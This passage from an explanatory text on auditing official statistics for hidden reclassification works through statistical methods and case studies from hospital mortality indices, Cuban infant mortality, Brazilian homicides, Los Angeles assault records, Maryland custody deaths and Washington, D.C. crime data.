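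The official reason for leaving the adjustment out is that trusts record palliative care very differently, according to NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026). The healthcare data company CHKS (2011) found that the range was already wide in the 2010–11 data, where the share with a palliative code averaged 16.4% but ran from under 2% at one trust to 39% at another. NHS Digital publishes each trust's share with the index, so readers can still see whether a trust has an unusual number of patients coded this way.

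An index that ignores the palliative care code will make a hospital with a large palliative unit look worse than it is, because patients who receive palliative care really are more likely to die. Telstra's *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022), slides from the company that took over Dr Foster's ratio, showed that among patients with septicaemia, those with the code were four times as likely to die as those without it. More than half of the trusts with poor results on the new index blamed coding, particularly palliative coding, according to HSJ's *Trusts blame high SHMIs on poor coding*.

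The slides recommended keeping the adjustment in the older ratio because every version of the model predicted deaths less well without it. The company later commissioned an outside review, which advised that removing the adjustment would be fairer, and Telstra Health UK dropped it from a revised ratio. Nearly a third of trusts moved to a different performance band under the revision, though it also changed several other parts of the model. Even a code that improves predictions for honest hospitals can be a bad basis for judging hospitals that choose how often to use it.

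Removing one code also doesn't protect an index from changes in how the others are used. The SHMI still adjusts for comorbidities, the other illnesses a patient has. Jacques and colleagues found that it fell 24% between 2005 and 2010, with fewer observed deaths and more expected ones. The share of patients with a recorded comorbidity rose from 26% to 35%, which they thought was mostly due to fuller recording. When they removed comorbidities from the model, the index fell 18% instead of 24%, so about a quarter of the improvement depended on how coders recorded comorbidities.

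### Stillbirths and newborn deaths in Cuba

In some cases the expected ratio comes from biology. A late fetal death is the death of a fetus after about 28 weeks of pregnancy, and an early neonatal death is the death of a live-born baby in its first week. Many of the same complications cause both, so the two rates tend to rise and fall together. Only early neonatal deaths count towards infant mortality, one of the most widely quoted measures of a country's health. If a baby dies minutes after delivery, a doctor can keep the death out of the infant mortality figures by recording it as a stillbirth.

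The economist Roberto Gonzalez (2015) applied the test to Cuba in *Infant Mortality in Cuba*. Cuba reported about six late fetal deaths for every early neonatal death, while the ratio in the comparison countries ranged from 1.04 to 3.03. Gonzalez estimated that Cuba's true infant mortality rate was between 7.45 and 11.16 per 1,000 live births, not the published 5.79. Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018) used these estimates in *Cuban infant mortality and longevity* and argued that government targets gave doctors a reason to relabel deaths.

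The formula above shows how much the answer depends on the expected ratio. If *E* is the published number of early neonatal deaths and the late fetal deaths number 6*E*, then

*x* = *E*(6 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

If Cuba's true ratio, *r*, were 3.03, doctors would have moved 0.74 deaths for every early neonatal death they reported. If it were 1.04, they would have moved 2.43, more than three times as many, and if it were six, they would have moved none.

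A high ratio of fetal to newborn deaths can have causes other than reclassification. Good intensive care for newborns raises the ratio because it prevents newborn deaths but not fetal deaths. Screening during pregnancy can also lead women to end pregnancies in which the baby would have died soon after birth, and this may reduce newborn deaths by more than late fetal deaths. Countries also differ in the minimum weight or length of pregnancy at which they register a fetal death.

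These objections weaken the estimate more than the suspicion of relabelling. Wealthy countries also have intensive care and prenatal screening, but their ratios are nowhere near six. Still, a comparison of national totals cannot rule out that an unusual combination of medical practice and registration rules explains Cuba's ratio. A more robust comparison would add the two kinds of death together, because relabelling a newborn's death as a stillbirth does not change the total. If Cuba's low infant mortality reflected better care around birth, the combined rate should also be low.

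### Predicting the cause of each death in Brazil

The size of a category such as "undetermined" depends on how many cases officials have failed to classify, so a ratio from other countries is of little help. In Brazil, a doctor who certifies a violent death has to classify it as a homicide, a suicide or an accident, or record the intent as undetermined when the information is missing. In the state of Rio de Janeiro, recorded homicides fell after 2006 while deaths of undetermined intent rose sharply.

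Daniel Cerqueira, an economist at the Brazilian government's research institute IPEA, estimated what those deaths were. In *Mapa dos homicídios ocultos no Brasil* (2013), he took violent deaths of known intent and modelled how the victim's characteristics and the circumstances of the death related to its cause. A young man who dies of a gunshot wound in the street is much more likely to be a homicide victim than an old woman who dies of a fall at home. For each undetermined death *i*, the model gives a probability *p*ᵢ of homicide, and the estimated number of hidden homicides is the sum of these probabilities:

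hidden homicides = Σ *p*ᵢ

Brazil recorded about 174,000 violent deaths of undetermined intent between 1996 and 2010. Cerqueira estimated that roughly 74% were homicides, or about 8,600 a year, which would make the true number of homicides 18.3% higher than the official one.

This design can find reclassified cases even when the destination category stays the same size, because it depends on the kinds of deaths the category contains. However, it assumes that undetermined deaths have the same mix of causes as known deaths with the same characteristics. If nine in ten gunshot deaths of known intent are homicides, the model will count 90 homicides among 100 similar undetermined deaths. The true number may be well below 90 if investigators quickly identify obvious murders and leave the ambiguous deaths unresolved, or above 90 if officials use the category to hide murders.

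A high estimate can also result from disorganisation. The doctor who certifies a death may never receive what the police learn later, so the death stays classified as undetermined even though nobody meant to hide anything. To distinguish this from manipulation, an auditor would want to check whether cases end up in the wrong category more often where someone has more to gain from it.

### Testing against the strength of the incentive

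In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei devised a test of this kind for tax evasion. When a shipment travels from Hong Kong to mainland China, both sides record it. Hong Kong's exporters have little reason to misreport, but Chinese importers pay tax at a rate that depends on the product. An importer can save money by declaring a lower value or by labelling the goods as a similar product with a lower tax.

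The two economists measured the gap between the values that Hong Kong and China recorded for each of more than a thousand types of product, then checked whether the gap was larger for products with higher taxes. In their simplest analysis, which used 1998 data, the gap was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of tax.

That result shows evasion but not its method. To detect relabelling, Fisman and Wei added the average tax on similar products:

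ln *X*ₖ − ln *M*ₖ = *a* + *bt*ₖ + *cu*ₖ + *e*ₖ

Here *X*ₖ is the value of product *k* in Hong Kong's export records and *M*ₖ is its value in China's import records, so the left side is the gap. On the right, *t*ₖ is the tax on the product, *u*ₖ is the average tax on similar products, and *e*ₖ is the part of the gap that the taxes do not explain. The constant *a* accounts for any difference between the two sets of records that affects every product equally.

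If importers only undervalued their goods, the tax on similar products would not matter, and *c* would be zero. If they relabel goods, they will declare some highly taxed goods as a similar product. China will then record more of that product than Hong Kong sent, or at least a smaller shortfall, and *c* will be negative. Fisman and Wei found that *b* was positive and *c* was negative. When they compared quantities instead of values, they again found signs of relabelling, but no evidence that importers under-reported the total quantity of goods.

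The same equation works for harm counts. The independent series replaces Hong Kong's records, the published count replaces China's, and the penalty for reporting a case in category *k* replaces the tax. A positive *b* means the published count falls further below the independent series where the penalty is higher. A negative *c* means cases are appearing in categories next to heavily penalised ones. The independent series can be incomplete as long as its shortfall is the same in every category, because the constant captures it.

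This comparison is harder with harm counts. A police force may have seven headline crimes rather than a thousand products, so the auditor usually has to compare many precincts or hospitals, or the same ones before and after the stakes change. Penalties also have no natural unit like a tax rate, and the most heavily penalised categories may be the hardest to record correctly for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Severe assaults, for example, matter more to a police chief than minor ones, but classifying them also requires more judgement about injuries and intent.

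The Canadian hospital data allow a simple version of the test, because only large hospitals had their ratios published. The table shows Chong and colleagues' figures for the share of patients with any palliative diagnosis.

| Hospitals | 2004–2006 | 2008–2010 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio published | 1.67% | 3.40% | 1.73 |
| Ratio not published | 1.78% | 3.18% | 1.40 |

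Palliative coding rose by 0.33 points more at hospitals whose ratios were published. If coding at these large hospitals would otherwise have risen as much as it did elsewhere, publication accounts for about a fifth of their increase, and shared causes such as the new guidelines and older patients account for the rest. The estimate could be too low if coders at small hospitals copied the practice of large ones, or too high if large hospitals were opening more palliative units. The researchers had to infer from size which hospitals had published ratios, and any mistakes would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they were.

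## Re-examining individual records

The Canadian hospital figures suggest that some patients received a palliative code they should not have had, but they don't show which ones. Identifying those patients requires reading individual records. In a *re-coding audit*, independent readers classify a sample of cases again under the written rules, and the auditor uses their corrections to estimate how many cases the publisher misclassified.

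### Which files to sample

An auditor who checks only assaults filed as serious will miss any serious assault that police filed as minor. The sample also has to include assaults filed as minor.

Suppose a police force publishes 9,000 serious assaults and 30,000 minor ones. Readers check 1,000 minor files, chosen at random, and decide that 30 of them describe serious assaults. Each file stands for 30 cases, so the sample implies about 900 moved cases. The 95% confidence interval is

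30,000 × (0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000))

or roughly 580 to 1,220. As with petit larceny in New York, a low error rate in the larger category has a bigger effect on the smaller one: 900 cases are 10% of the published count of serious assaults.

Some of the 9,000 cases recorded as serious will be misclassified too. If readers check 500 of them and find 15 that should have been minor, police overstated about 270 of the 9,000. The net undercount is then 900 − 270 = 630, or 7% of the published figure instead of 10%. Its confidence interval runs from about 285 to 975, allowing for sampling error in both samples.

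### How to read them

A reader who sees that police called an attack a simple assault may defer to that label, and one who knows that the auditor suspects downgrading may favor a more serious label. The auditor should therefore remove the original code and any sign of later changes, and mix files from both categories so that readers cannot guess which category a file came from.

Two people should read each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The auditor should also report how often the first two agreed before any discussion. The raw percentage flatters them when errors are rare. If two readers each picked 3% of the files at random and called them serious, they would still agree on 94% of files, nearly always because both had chosen "minor". A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

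κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of files on which the readers agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two readers who agreed on 98% of these files would have a kappa of about 0.66, which is decent but weaker agreement than 98% suggests.

False alarms matter for the same reason. If readers wrongly call 1% of the correctly filed minor cases serious, they add about 290 false cases to the estimate of 900. An auditor can correct for this if the correct classification of some files is already known.

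### Los Angeles

Between 2009 and 2015, police auditors, journalists and an inspector general re-read assault records in Los Angeles. Under FBI rules, an assault is aggravated if the attacker used or threatened to use a dangerous weapon or caused a serious injury, and occasionally if the attacker only meant to cause one. As in Milwaukee, the published figures for serious crime leave out simple assaults.

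In a 2012 audit, Los Angeles police reviewers examined 105 assaults from a single month. They judged that 3% were aggravated assaults misfiled as minor, enough to raise that month's aggravated total by about 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD records reveal flaws in crime reporting*. As in the worked example, a small share of simple assaults equals a larger share of aggravated ones, because Los Angeles records three to four simple assaults for every aggravated one. But the 3% represents only about three files, so the true error rate could have been from under 1% to about 8%, and the undercount from about 2% to more than 25%. In 2009 the department's auditors had checked 383 simple assaults and found one in ten wrong, so there was very little evidence for the apparent improvement.

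*LAPD Misclassified Nearly 1,200 Crimes*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation published in August 2014, used short summaries of more than 94,000 crimes from the year to September 2013. Reporters searched the summaries for words such as "stab" and "knife", read thousands of them, and listed almost 1,400 violent crimes that police seemed to have recorded as minor offences. Five outside specialists reviewed a random sample of 400 of these and agreed with the reporters on 90%. The police department reviewed another 200 and conceded that 89% were misclassified. After dropping disputed cases and others like them, the reporters had almost 1,100 misclassified aggravated assaults, which would have raised the official total for that offence by almost 14%.

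Those checks show that most of the cases on the list belonged there. They don't measure how many cases the reporters missed, such as a stabbing whose two-sentence summary left out the knife. Only one specialist reviewed each of the 400 incidents, so nobody could measure whether specialists would have agreed about the same incident.

The Office of the Inspector General of the Los Angeles Police Commission, a civilian body that oversees the department, used a design that could find such cases. For its *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015), staff drew two samples covering 2008 to 2014. One came from about 2,500 minor-crime reports a year whose database codes suggested something worse, such as a weapon or a chokehold. The other came from the remaining simple assaults. The staff read the reports for 3,856 cases and weighted the results by how common each kind of case was. Sampling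 the suspicious group heavily gave them many errors to study, and the weights stopped those errors from inflating the total.

The reviewers estimated that about 9% of simple assaults were actually aggravated assaults. Together with a few cases from other minor categories, that came to about 3,700 missing aggravated assaults a year, or 36% of the recorded number. The reviewers could see how police had classified each case, so their readings were not blind. The second sample was also small, at roughly 220 files a year, so each file represented well over 100 assaults.

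The inspector general's figure is more than twice the newspaper's, partly because his staff had full reports to read and partly because of the classification rules. About 36% of the errors involved strangulation or brandishing a weapon. Before 2015 the department generally did not treat brandishing as aggravated assault, and the FBI's manual did not mention strangulation. Without these cases, the undercount would be about 23% instead of 36%. The FBI's guidance supports the inspector general's reading, but many of these errors came from a department-wide practice rather than clerical mistakes.

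The files also showed how the errors happened. Officers titled their reports under California's criminal law, and clerks converted the titles into FBI categories. Felony battery had no code of its own, so clerks tended to enter it as battery, which the computer counted as simple assault. In more than three-quarters of domestic violence and child abuse reports from 2008 to 2013, the title did not specify whether the assault was simple or aggravated, and clerks often chose the code for simple assault.

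An internal investigation found that one detective had downgraded nearly 100 serious assaults in seven months of 2008. Two clerks said he had ordered them to record all domestic violence as minor. His captain concluded that he was trying to "cook the books", but the police chief decided that he had not acted deliberately. A citywide error rate would hide a case like this, so an auditor should also count errors by person.

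### Errors in the other direction

The newspaper's reporters searched for serious crimes among those recorded as minor, and the inspector general's staff sampled only minor categories, so neither could properly measure how often minor crimes were recorded as serious. The police department's next audit measured errors in both directions using a random sample of about 1,000 serious and minor assaults from 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD continued to misclassify serious attacks last year, audit finds*. About 8% of the assaults recorded as simple should have been classified as aggravated, and about 6% of those recorded as aggravated should have been classified as simple.

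The two rates look similar, but they apply to categories of very different sizes. For every 100 recorded aggravated assaults, there were perhaps 350 simple ones. Police had therefore recorded about 28 aggravated assaults as simple and 6 simple assaults as aggravated, so the true number of aggravated assaults was about 122. On these figures, police misclassified 23% of aggravated assaults but less than 2% of simple ones. Either pressure from above or a shared misreading of the rules could produce that imbalance.

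The official figure of 23% for 2014 is this kind of net undercount. The inspector general corrected it from the audit's 19%, which probably came from dividing the missing cases by the corrected count instead of the published count. Missing cases equal to 23% of the published count are 19% of the corrected count. For 2008 to 2014, the inspector general's office subtracted the department's 6% from its own 36% and got a net undercount of 30%.

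### Does a constant error leave the trend intact?

In its response to the newspaper, the department argued that some error exists every year, so the reported decline in crime remained valid (LAPD, 2014). It also said that the 1,200 miscoded crimes were only 1.3% of the 94,000 reported. That percentage is correct but not very relevant, because the total includes crimes such as burglaries, which nobody had accused the police of misfiling as simple assaults. The argument about the trend was better, but the newspaper had examined only one year and could not test it. Days after the investigation appeared, the inspector general announced that he would examine several years to see whether the reported drops were accurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inaccurate LAPD crime statistics prompt larger investigation* (2014).

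Published figures show the correct percentage change in serious cases only if the share of serious cases misfiled as minor stays constant. A constant error rate among cases recorded as minor is not enough. Suppose 10% of the 30,000 assaults recorded as minor in each of two years are actually serious, and the published count of serious assaults falls from 9,000 to 6,000, or 33%. Adding the 3,000 misfiled assaults to each year's count shows that the true number fell from 12,000 to 9,000, or 25%.

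Something like this happened in Los Angeles, on a smaller scale. The table gives the inspector general's estimates before any subtraction for overstated cases.

| Year | Recorded as aggravated | Estimated number misfiled | Undercount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 12,960 | 3,824 | 30% |
| 2009 | 11,413 | 3,806 | 33% |
| 2010 | 10,147 | 4,565 | 45% |
| 2011 | 9,582 | 3,241 | 34% |
| 2012 | 9,103 | 3,516 | 39% |
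| 2013 | 8,589 | 3,215 | 37% |
| 2014 | 10,530 | 3,536 | 34% |

From 2008 to 2013 the recorded number fell 34% and the corrected number fell 30%, so the department was mostly right. The inspector general's staff found no statistically significant differences in the rate between years, and thought that even the high figure for 2010 might be sampling error. But their margins of error were too wide to rule out a modest drift.

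Los Angeles Times' *LAPD underreported serious assaults, skewing crime stats for 8 years* (2015) extended the analysis to records from 2005 to the autumn of 2012, using a computer program trained on the cases from the reporters' first investigation. The reporters estimated that police had misfiled 14,000 serious assaults at a roughly steady rate, undercounting them by 16%. Because the program learned from their list, it probably missed the same kinds of cases the reporters had missed.

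The department's figures stopped being comparable from year to year when it began to fix the problem. It retrained hundreds of staff from late 2014, and the undercount fell to about 18% in the first quarter of 2015. The department was reporting a 27% rise in aggravated assaults for that year. With the misfiled cases added to both years, the projected rise was 13%, so better recording had roughly doubled the apparent increase.

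### Deaths in custody in Maryland

Classifying a death can require more judgement than classifying an assault. American medical examiners have to put each death into one of five categories: natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. Homicide here means a death caused by another person's deliberate act, whether or not that person meant to kill or committed a crime. If a man with heart disease would have survived if he had not been held face down, the professional guidelines favour classifying his death as a homicide.

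In 2021 David Fowler, Maryland's former chief medical examiner, testified that the manner of George Floyd's death under a Minneapolis policeman's knee was "undetermined". More than 450 medical experts then called for a review of deaths in custody during Fowler's tenure, from 2003 to 2019. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) published the review's results.

The design team started with 1,313 deaths in custody and searched the records for terms associated with restraint, which left 142. They obtained complete files for 136 of these and added three cases from public databases. After removing deaths with no autopsy and deaths that restraint obviously did not cause, such as shootings, they had 87.

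Staff then blacked out the office's conclusions, the names and anything that might reveal the dead person's race. Three forensic pathologists from a panel of 12 read each file independently. They recorded an opinion before seeing the autopsy photographs, which showed skin colour, and could revise it afterwards. They changed their view of the manner of death in only 9 of 255 reviews. The team could not hide whether police had applied the restraint, because details such as handcuffs revealed it.

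All three reviewers agreed from the start in 38 cases. They met to discuss the files for the other 49 and reached agreement in 36 of those.

| The office's ruling | Cases | Reviewers agreed on homicide | Reviewers agreed on another ruling | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Natural | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 59 | 29 | 19 | 11 |
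| Total | 87 | 48 | 26 | 13 |

The reviewers found four times as many homicides as the office had, including all 12 of the office's. Discussion can push a hesitant reviewer towards the majority, so a more cautious figure is the 30 deaths that all three independently called homicides, which is still two and a half times the office's count.

Agreement between the reviewers was otherwise modest. The published totals imply a three-reader kappa of about 0.3 at best. One reviewer called 31% of cases homicides and another called 82%, though they read different sets of files. The cases were hard and the records poor. In 75 of the 87 cases, at least one reviewer considered the information about how long the restraint lasted inadequate. According to the professional guidelines, there is often no right or wrong answer when opinions differ.

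A pathologist reading the files in 2024 also knew things that the original examiner may not have known. Some of the main research on the dangers of face-down restraint appeared after 2019. In 42 of the cases the office had cited "excited delirium" or something similar, a supposed state of fatal agitation that the National Association of Medical Examiners stopped supporting as a cause of death only in 2023. But the guideline about deaths that would not have happened without another person's act dates from 2002, so changing science cannot excuse every ruling.

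National data can help show whether the reviewers were unusually strict. *Mortality Classification for Deaths With Nonfirearm Force by Police, 2012-2021* reports that 268 of 940 deaths (29%) were ruled homicides. In the 68 audit cases where police applied the restraint, Maryland's office classified 5 deaths (7%) as homicides, while the reviewers classified 35 (51%) that way. The office was well below the national rate and the reviewers were well above it, so both an unusual office and strict reviewers may have contributed to the gap. The comparison is approximate because the study and the audit selected cases differently.

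Disagreement was also more common when police were involved. Of the deaths that reviewers called homicides, the office had ruled otherwise in 30 of 35 involving restraint by police and 6 of 13 involving restraint by other people. The audit team warned that this difference could have causes other than favouritism. Because the team chose cases for their connection with restraint, the error rate cannot be applied to the other 1,200 or so deaths in custody.

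Prosecutors are now reviewing 41 of the deaths, the 36 disputed ones plus five that two of the three reviewers called homicides, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *First Annual Report on OCME Audit Case Reviews* (2025). They have declined to reopen some, including the 2012 death of Yekuna McDonald, for lack of evidence of a crime. A homicide ruling doesn't imply a crime, so these decisions don't contradict the reviewers. But the medical examiner's office has not changed any of the 41 death certificates, according to WGMD's *Audit Case Review Concluded in 2012 Death of Yekuna McDonald*.

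### Linking records from two sources

Re-reading files works only for cases that have a file. To find the others, an auditor can use *record linkage*, which matches individual cases in the publisher's records with cases in an independent list. The English police inspectors did something similar in 2014 when they compared calls with crime records. Where names or identification numbers are missing, the auditor can match on a combination of age, sex, date, place and similar details, and accept pairs whose details are unlikely to agree by chance.

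If two matched records have different labels, the case may have been reclassified, and the auditor can read both files to see which label is right. A case that appears only in the independent list may have gone unrecorded in the statistics, or the auditor may have failed to match it.

Some cases will be on neither list. *Capture–recapture*, which the Department for Transport used for road casualties, estimates how many. Suppose the publisher's list has 400 cases, an independent list has 300, and 150 cases are on both. The publisher caught half of the cases on the independent list. If it also caught half of all cases, the total is about 800. Chapman's formula is a slightly adjusted version that behaves better when there are few matches:

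*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the lists and *m* is the number of matches. The result is 401 × 301 / 151 − 1, or about 798, with a 95% confidence interval from about 727 to 869. The two lists together contain 550 different cases, so about 248 are on neither list.

This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Real lists often break that assumption, so very different totals can produce the same two lists. Hospital staff may call the police about a stabbing, and severe injuries are more likely than slight ones to reach both institutions. Both effects create too many matches, which makes the estimate too low. If victims tend to go to one institution instead of the other, there are too few matches and the estimate is too high.

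| True total | Matches expected if the lists were independent | Matches found | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 150 | 798 |
| 800 | 150 | 150 | 798 |
| 600 | 200 | 150 | 798 |

The confidence interval includes only the middle total because it reflects chance but not dependence. Estimating severe and slight cases separately removes the part of the dependence that comes from severity. A third list also helps, because the auditor can then check whether cases on the first list appear on the second more often than other known cases do.

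Matching errors can distort the estimate as much. If the auditor finds only 120 of the 150 true matches, the estimate rises from 798 to about 997. Before correction, the road-casualty estimate could have been off by about this much.

### Injuries at work

American employers record their own workers' injuries, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of employers to produce the national figures. An injured worker may also claim workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages, and the claim creates a second record of the injury.

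Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched the cases that Michigan employers reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1999 to 2001 with compensation claims and three other sets of records. They found that the national system missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses in Michigan, and as much as 68% when they used capture–recapture to estimate how many cases appeared in none of the sources.

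Most of the undercount therefore came from cases recorded elsewhere, so it depends little on the assumption of independence and far more on the matching and the definitions. A missed match makes an injury the employer reported look unreported, and some compensation claims are for conditions that federal rules did not require the employer to record. Both would make 61% too high. The extra 7 points could be too low, because a worker who fears dismissal may neither tell the employer nor file a claim, which would leave the injury off both lists.

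## Separating manipulation from error and real change

Matching and re-reading records can show that a case is in the wrong category, but not why someone put it there. A clerk who misunderstands a rule and a commander who wants a better figure may make identical entries. An auditor therefore has to work out how each possible cause would affect the records, then check where those effects would differ.

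### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion about the rules | Errors in every unit that handles a difficult type of case, including units with nothing to gain | Error rates by type of case, before and after training |
| New evidence in a case | Changes that follow a witness statement, a video or a medical report | Dated entries in the case file |
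| A new legal category | Cases that appear in the new category from the day the law takes effect, in every unit | The date of the law, and which older categories shrank |
| A change in what the public reports | Fewer calls and fewer records, but correct labels on the records that exist | Victim surveys and hospital data |
| Real change | A similar change in independent series | Independent and anchor series |
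| Manipulation | Errors that mostly improve the headline figure and cluster where pressure is greatest | Edit logs, messages and testimony |

A city can have less crime, unclear rules and a few dishonest supervisors in the same year, so the auditor should estimate how many cases each cause accounts for.

Supervisors often cite new evidence when they defend a change, so this explanation needs particular care. If new evidence was the real reason, the file should contain it, with a date before the change. Changes based on new evidence may still go mostly in one direction. Where officers record the most serious plausible offence at the scene, later evidence will mostly lower it. Comparing supervisors who handle similar cases allows for this.

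### From a pattern to intent

Errors that nearly all improve the headline figure are suspicious, because careless errors tend to worsen it when minor cases outnumber serious ones. Suppose 1,000 serious and 3,500 minor assaults take place, and careless staff misfile 5% of each. They would downgrade 50 and upgrade 175. Even equal numbers of downgrades and upgrades would therefore mean that staff misfiled serious cases at a higher rate. But one misunderstood rule can make every error go the same way, as the rule about brandishing a weapon did in Los Angeles.

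Timing helps to separate manipulation from error. Staff who misunderstand a rule will misapply it all year, while staff who want to meet a target have the most reason to downgrade cases just before someone checks the figure. An auditor can compare error rates in the days before a crime briefing, or in the last weeks of the year, with rates at other times.

Errors may also cluster in particular units. If 3% of thefts across a city are recorded under a lesser offence, a district with 1,000 thefts should have about 30 recorded that way, and chance would rarely produce more than 41. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain 60, but the district may have many shops, and shoplifting may often fit the lesser offence. The auditor has to compare how shoplifting is recorded in that district and elsewhere.

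Even a good statistical test will flag many honest supervisors if manipulation is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 supervisors manipulate their figures, and a test flags 90% of them along with 10% of the honest ones. It flags 45 manipulators and 95 honest supervisors, so about two-thirds of those it flags are honest.

To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence that a person knew the right category and chose another to change the figure. Edit logs can show who made a change and when, but not what that person believed. An admission, or an email that gives the reason for a change, is much more direct evidence. Testimony about other people, such as the surveys of retired New York officers, is weaker, and witnesses under investigation may want to shift the blame.

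### Washington's five inquiries

All these kinds of evidence came up in Washington, D.C., where the police publish a daily count of nine serious offences. In May 2025 the Metropolitan Police Department put a district commander, Michael Pulliam, on leave over changes to crime data. He denied wrongdoing. In August President Trump declared a crime emergency, took temporary control of the department and called its statistics "phony".

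Republican staff then interviewed eight current and former district commanders for the House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025). Five days later, the committee's Democrats used the same interviews to argue the opposite in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). Federal prosecutors also investigated, and a draft of their findings dated 10 December 2025 leaked to the press. House Republicans subpoenaed a 554-page report by the police department's internal affairs investigators, according to Axios' *Comer subpoenas D.C. police for crime data manipulation report* (2026). The D.C. Office of the Inspector General finished its inspection in July 2026.

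| Inquiry | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| House majority staff | Interviews with eight commanders | Testimony about pressure and some ordered downgrades |
| House Democratic staff | The same interviews, and outside data on crime | Testimony that crime had fallen and that nobody ordered manipulation |
| Federal prosecutors | Nearly 6,000 police reports and more than 50 witnesses | Many misclassified reports, but no criminal charges |
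| Internal affairs | Changes by individual officers, and interviews | 19 officers linked to misconduct, of whom 13 face dismissal |
| Inspector general | Written rules, the records system, 30 interviews and a sample of 107 rejected reports | A long breakdown in controls |

Most of these investigators had a stake in the answer, so their evidence is most convincing where it went against their own interests. Trump had justified the takeover partly by doubting the city's figures, and the chief prosecutor, Jeanine Pirro, was his appointee. The Democrats wanted to discredit the takeover, and the police department was investigating itself. Mayor Muriel Bowser, who had her own record to defend, complained that politics had driven the majority's findings, according to Fox News' *DOJ investigating DC crime stats after allegations of doctored reports*.

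### Thefts

The best evidence of deliberate downgrading concerns thefts. Internal affairs investigators found that one captain had changed 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", a lesser offence that the daily report leaves out. He admitted labelling crimes as less severe than they were and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff", as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The admission is credible because it put his job at risk, but his account of the motive is less certain, since it shifts blame to his superiors.

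The practice predated the leadership he blamed. According to court records from a former sergeant's lawsuit, cited by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, an official asked a captain in 2018 to find a solution to the thefts that were driving up a district's statistics. The captain and a lieutenant chose the same lesser offence, and the lieutenant acknowledged that they did so because the daily report did not track it. That explanation is clearer evidence of motive than any error rate could be. In March 2019 another captain emailed officers asking them to reclassify minor thefts in this way.

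The Second District, which includes the White House and Dupont Circle, used the lesser offence far more than other districts, followed by the Fifth District. This pattern fits local decisions by supervisors better than a citywide misunderstanding, though the kinds of theft may also differ between districts.

Pulliam's case is harder to judge. Investigators found that he had reclassified 157 offences, and he told them he had done it for accuracy. A lawyer for one of the accused captains similarly told Gathright and Davies, in *Multiple D.C. police leaders face firing, some tied to crime stats probe*, that the investigation had swept up managers who were only correcting mistakes. Readers blind to the earlier labels could test this defence by classifying the 157 files again. If Pulliam was correcting errors, the readers should usually agree with his new labels, and his changes should include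 upgrades as well as downgrades. If they usually preferred the original labels, he could still say that he misunderstood the rules, unless someone had warned him about them.

None of the 360 thefts affects the violent crime figures, which were the main subject of the dispute between Trump and the city.

### Burglaries and armed assaults

One commander told House staff about burglary calls that officers had filed as two offenses, unlawful entry and theft. In a typical case, a resident came home to find the door open and the television gone. The commander said the lesser labels were technically true, but the facts amounted to burglary, and unlawful entry does not appear in the daily report. New York prosecutors had found the same kind of splitting.

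Internal affairs investigators found that the Seventh District frequently misclassified burglaries and armed assaults, and a lieutenant told them that everyone knew it was "cooking the books". Officers had earlier compiled a list of as many as 150 possible misclassifications there, according to Fox News' *Rank-and-file DC officers accuse superiors of downgrading crimes to mask real levels*. Supervisors later upgraded about half of them. Those upgrades would have put the cases back in the final count, so a list of initial misclassifications overstates the lasting undercount.

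Armed assaults are the most disputed category. The city council had created intermediate offences, including endangerment with a firearm, which covers reckless shooting that hits nobody. The daily report includes assault with a dangerous weapon but not the new offence. One commander described reporting a shooting with no injuries to a superior as an armed assault. The superior consulted an executive assistant chief, then told the commander it was endangerment. When the commander asked whether this was a question or an order, the superior replied that the executive assistant chief had decided.

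The commander considered the department's use of the new offence inappropriate. Another commander thought most such cases would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharge of a weapon, which is less serious, and this would mean the new law had raised their severity. The compensation test could help here, because if the second commander is right, the count of unlawful discharges should have fallen when the new offence took effect, with no matching fall in armed assaults.

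The prosecutors' draft gives more support to the second commander. According to the House Democrats, the prosecutors found six misclassified endangerment reports, none of which should have been classified as armed assault. The prosecutors also found ten reports of aggravated assault, another offence that the daily report leaves out, that should have been classified as armed assault.

The draft's overall error rates were much higher. Prosecutors reviewed 191 reports of aggravated assault and judged 63 of them, about 33%, to be misclassified. If the ten cases came from this group, only about 5% of the reports belonged in the published count of armed assaults. The undercount can therefore be much smaller than the misclassification rate, because a wrong label affects a headline category only if the case belongs there. The prosecutors also judged 68% of the reports labelled "pending investigation"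 to be misclassified, including robberies and assaults. The pending label may have hidden more serious crime than the new offences did.

In December, Pirro announced that "a significant number" of reports had been misclassified, making crime appear lower than it was, but that the conduct did not amount to a crime, Fox News reported. Nobody can use her finding to correct the published totals without knowing how the reviewers chose the nearly 6,000 reports.

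### Pressure and orders

The House majority's report has much stronger evidence of pressure on commanders than of orders to reclassify crimes. Commanders described crime briefings five times a week, two of them in person, at which Chief Pamela Smith criticised them in front of colleagues. One said the chief had threatened to replace a commander after a weekend of robberies and burglaries. Another agreed that officers feared being transferred if their crime numbers rose. Smith also required commanders to tell senior officials about crimes that would affect the daily report before anyone classified them.

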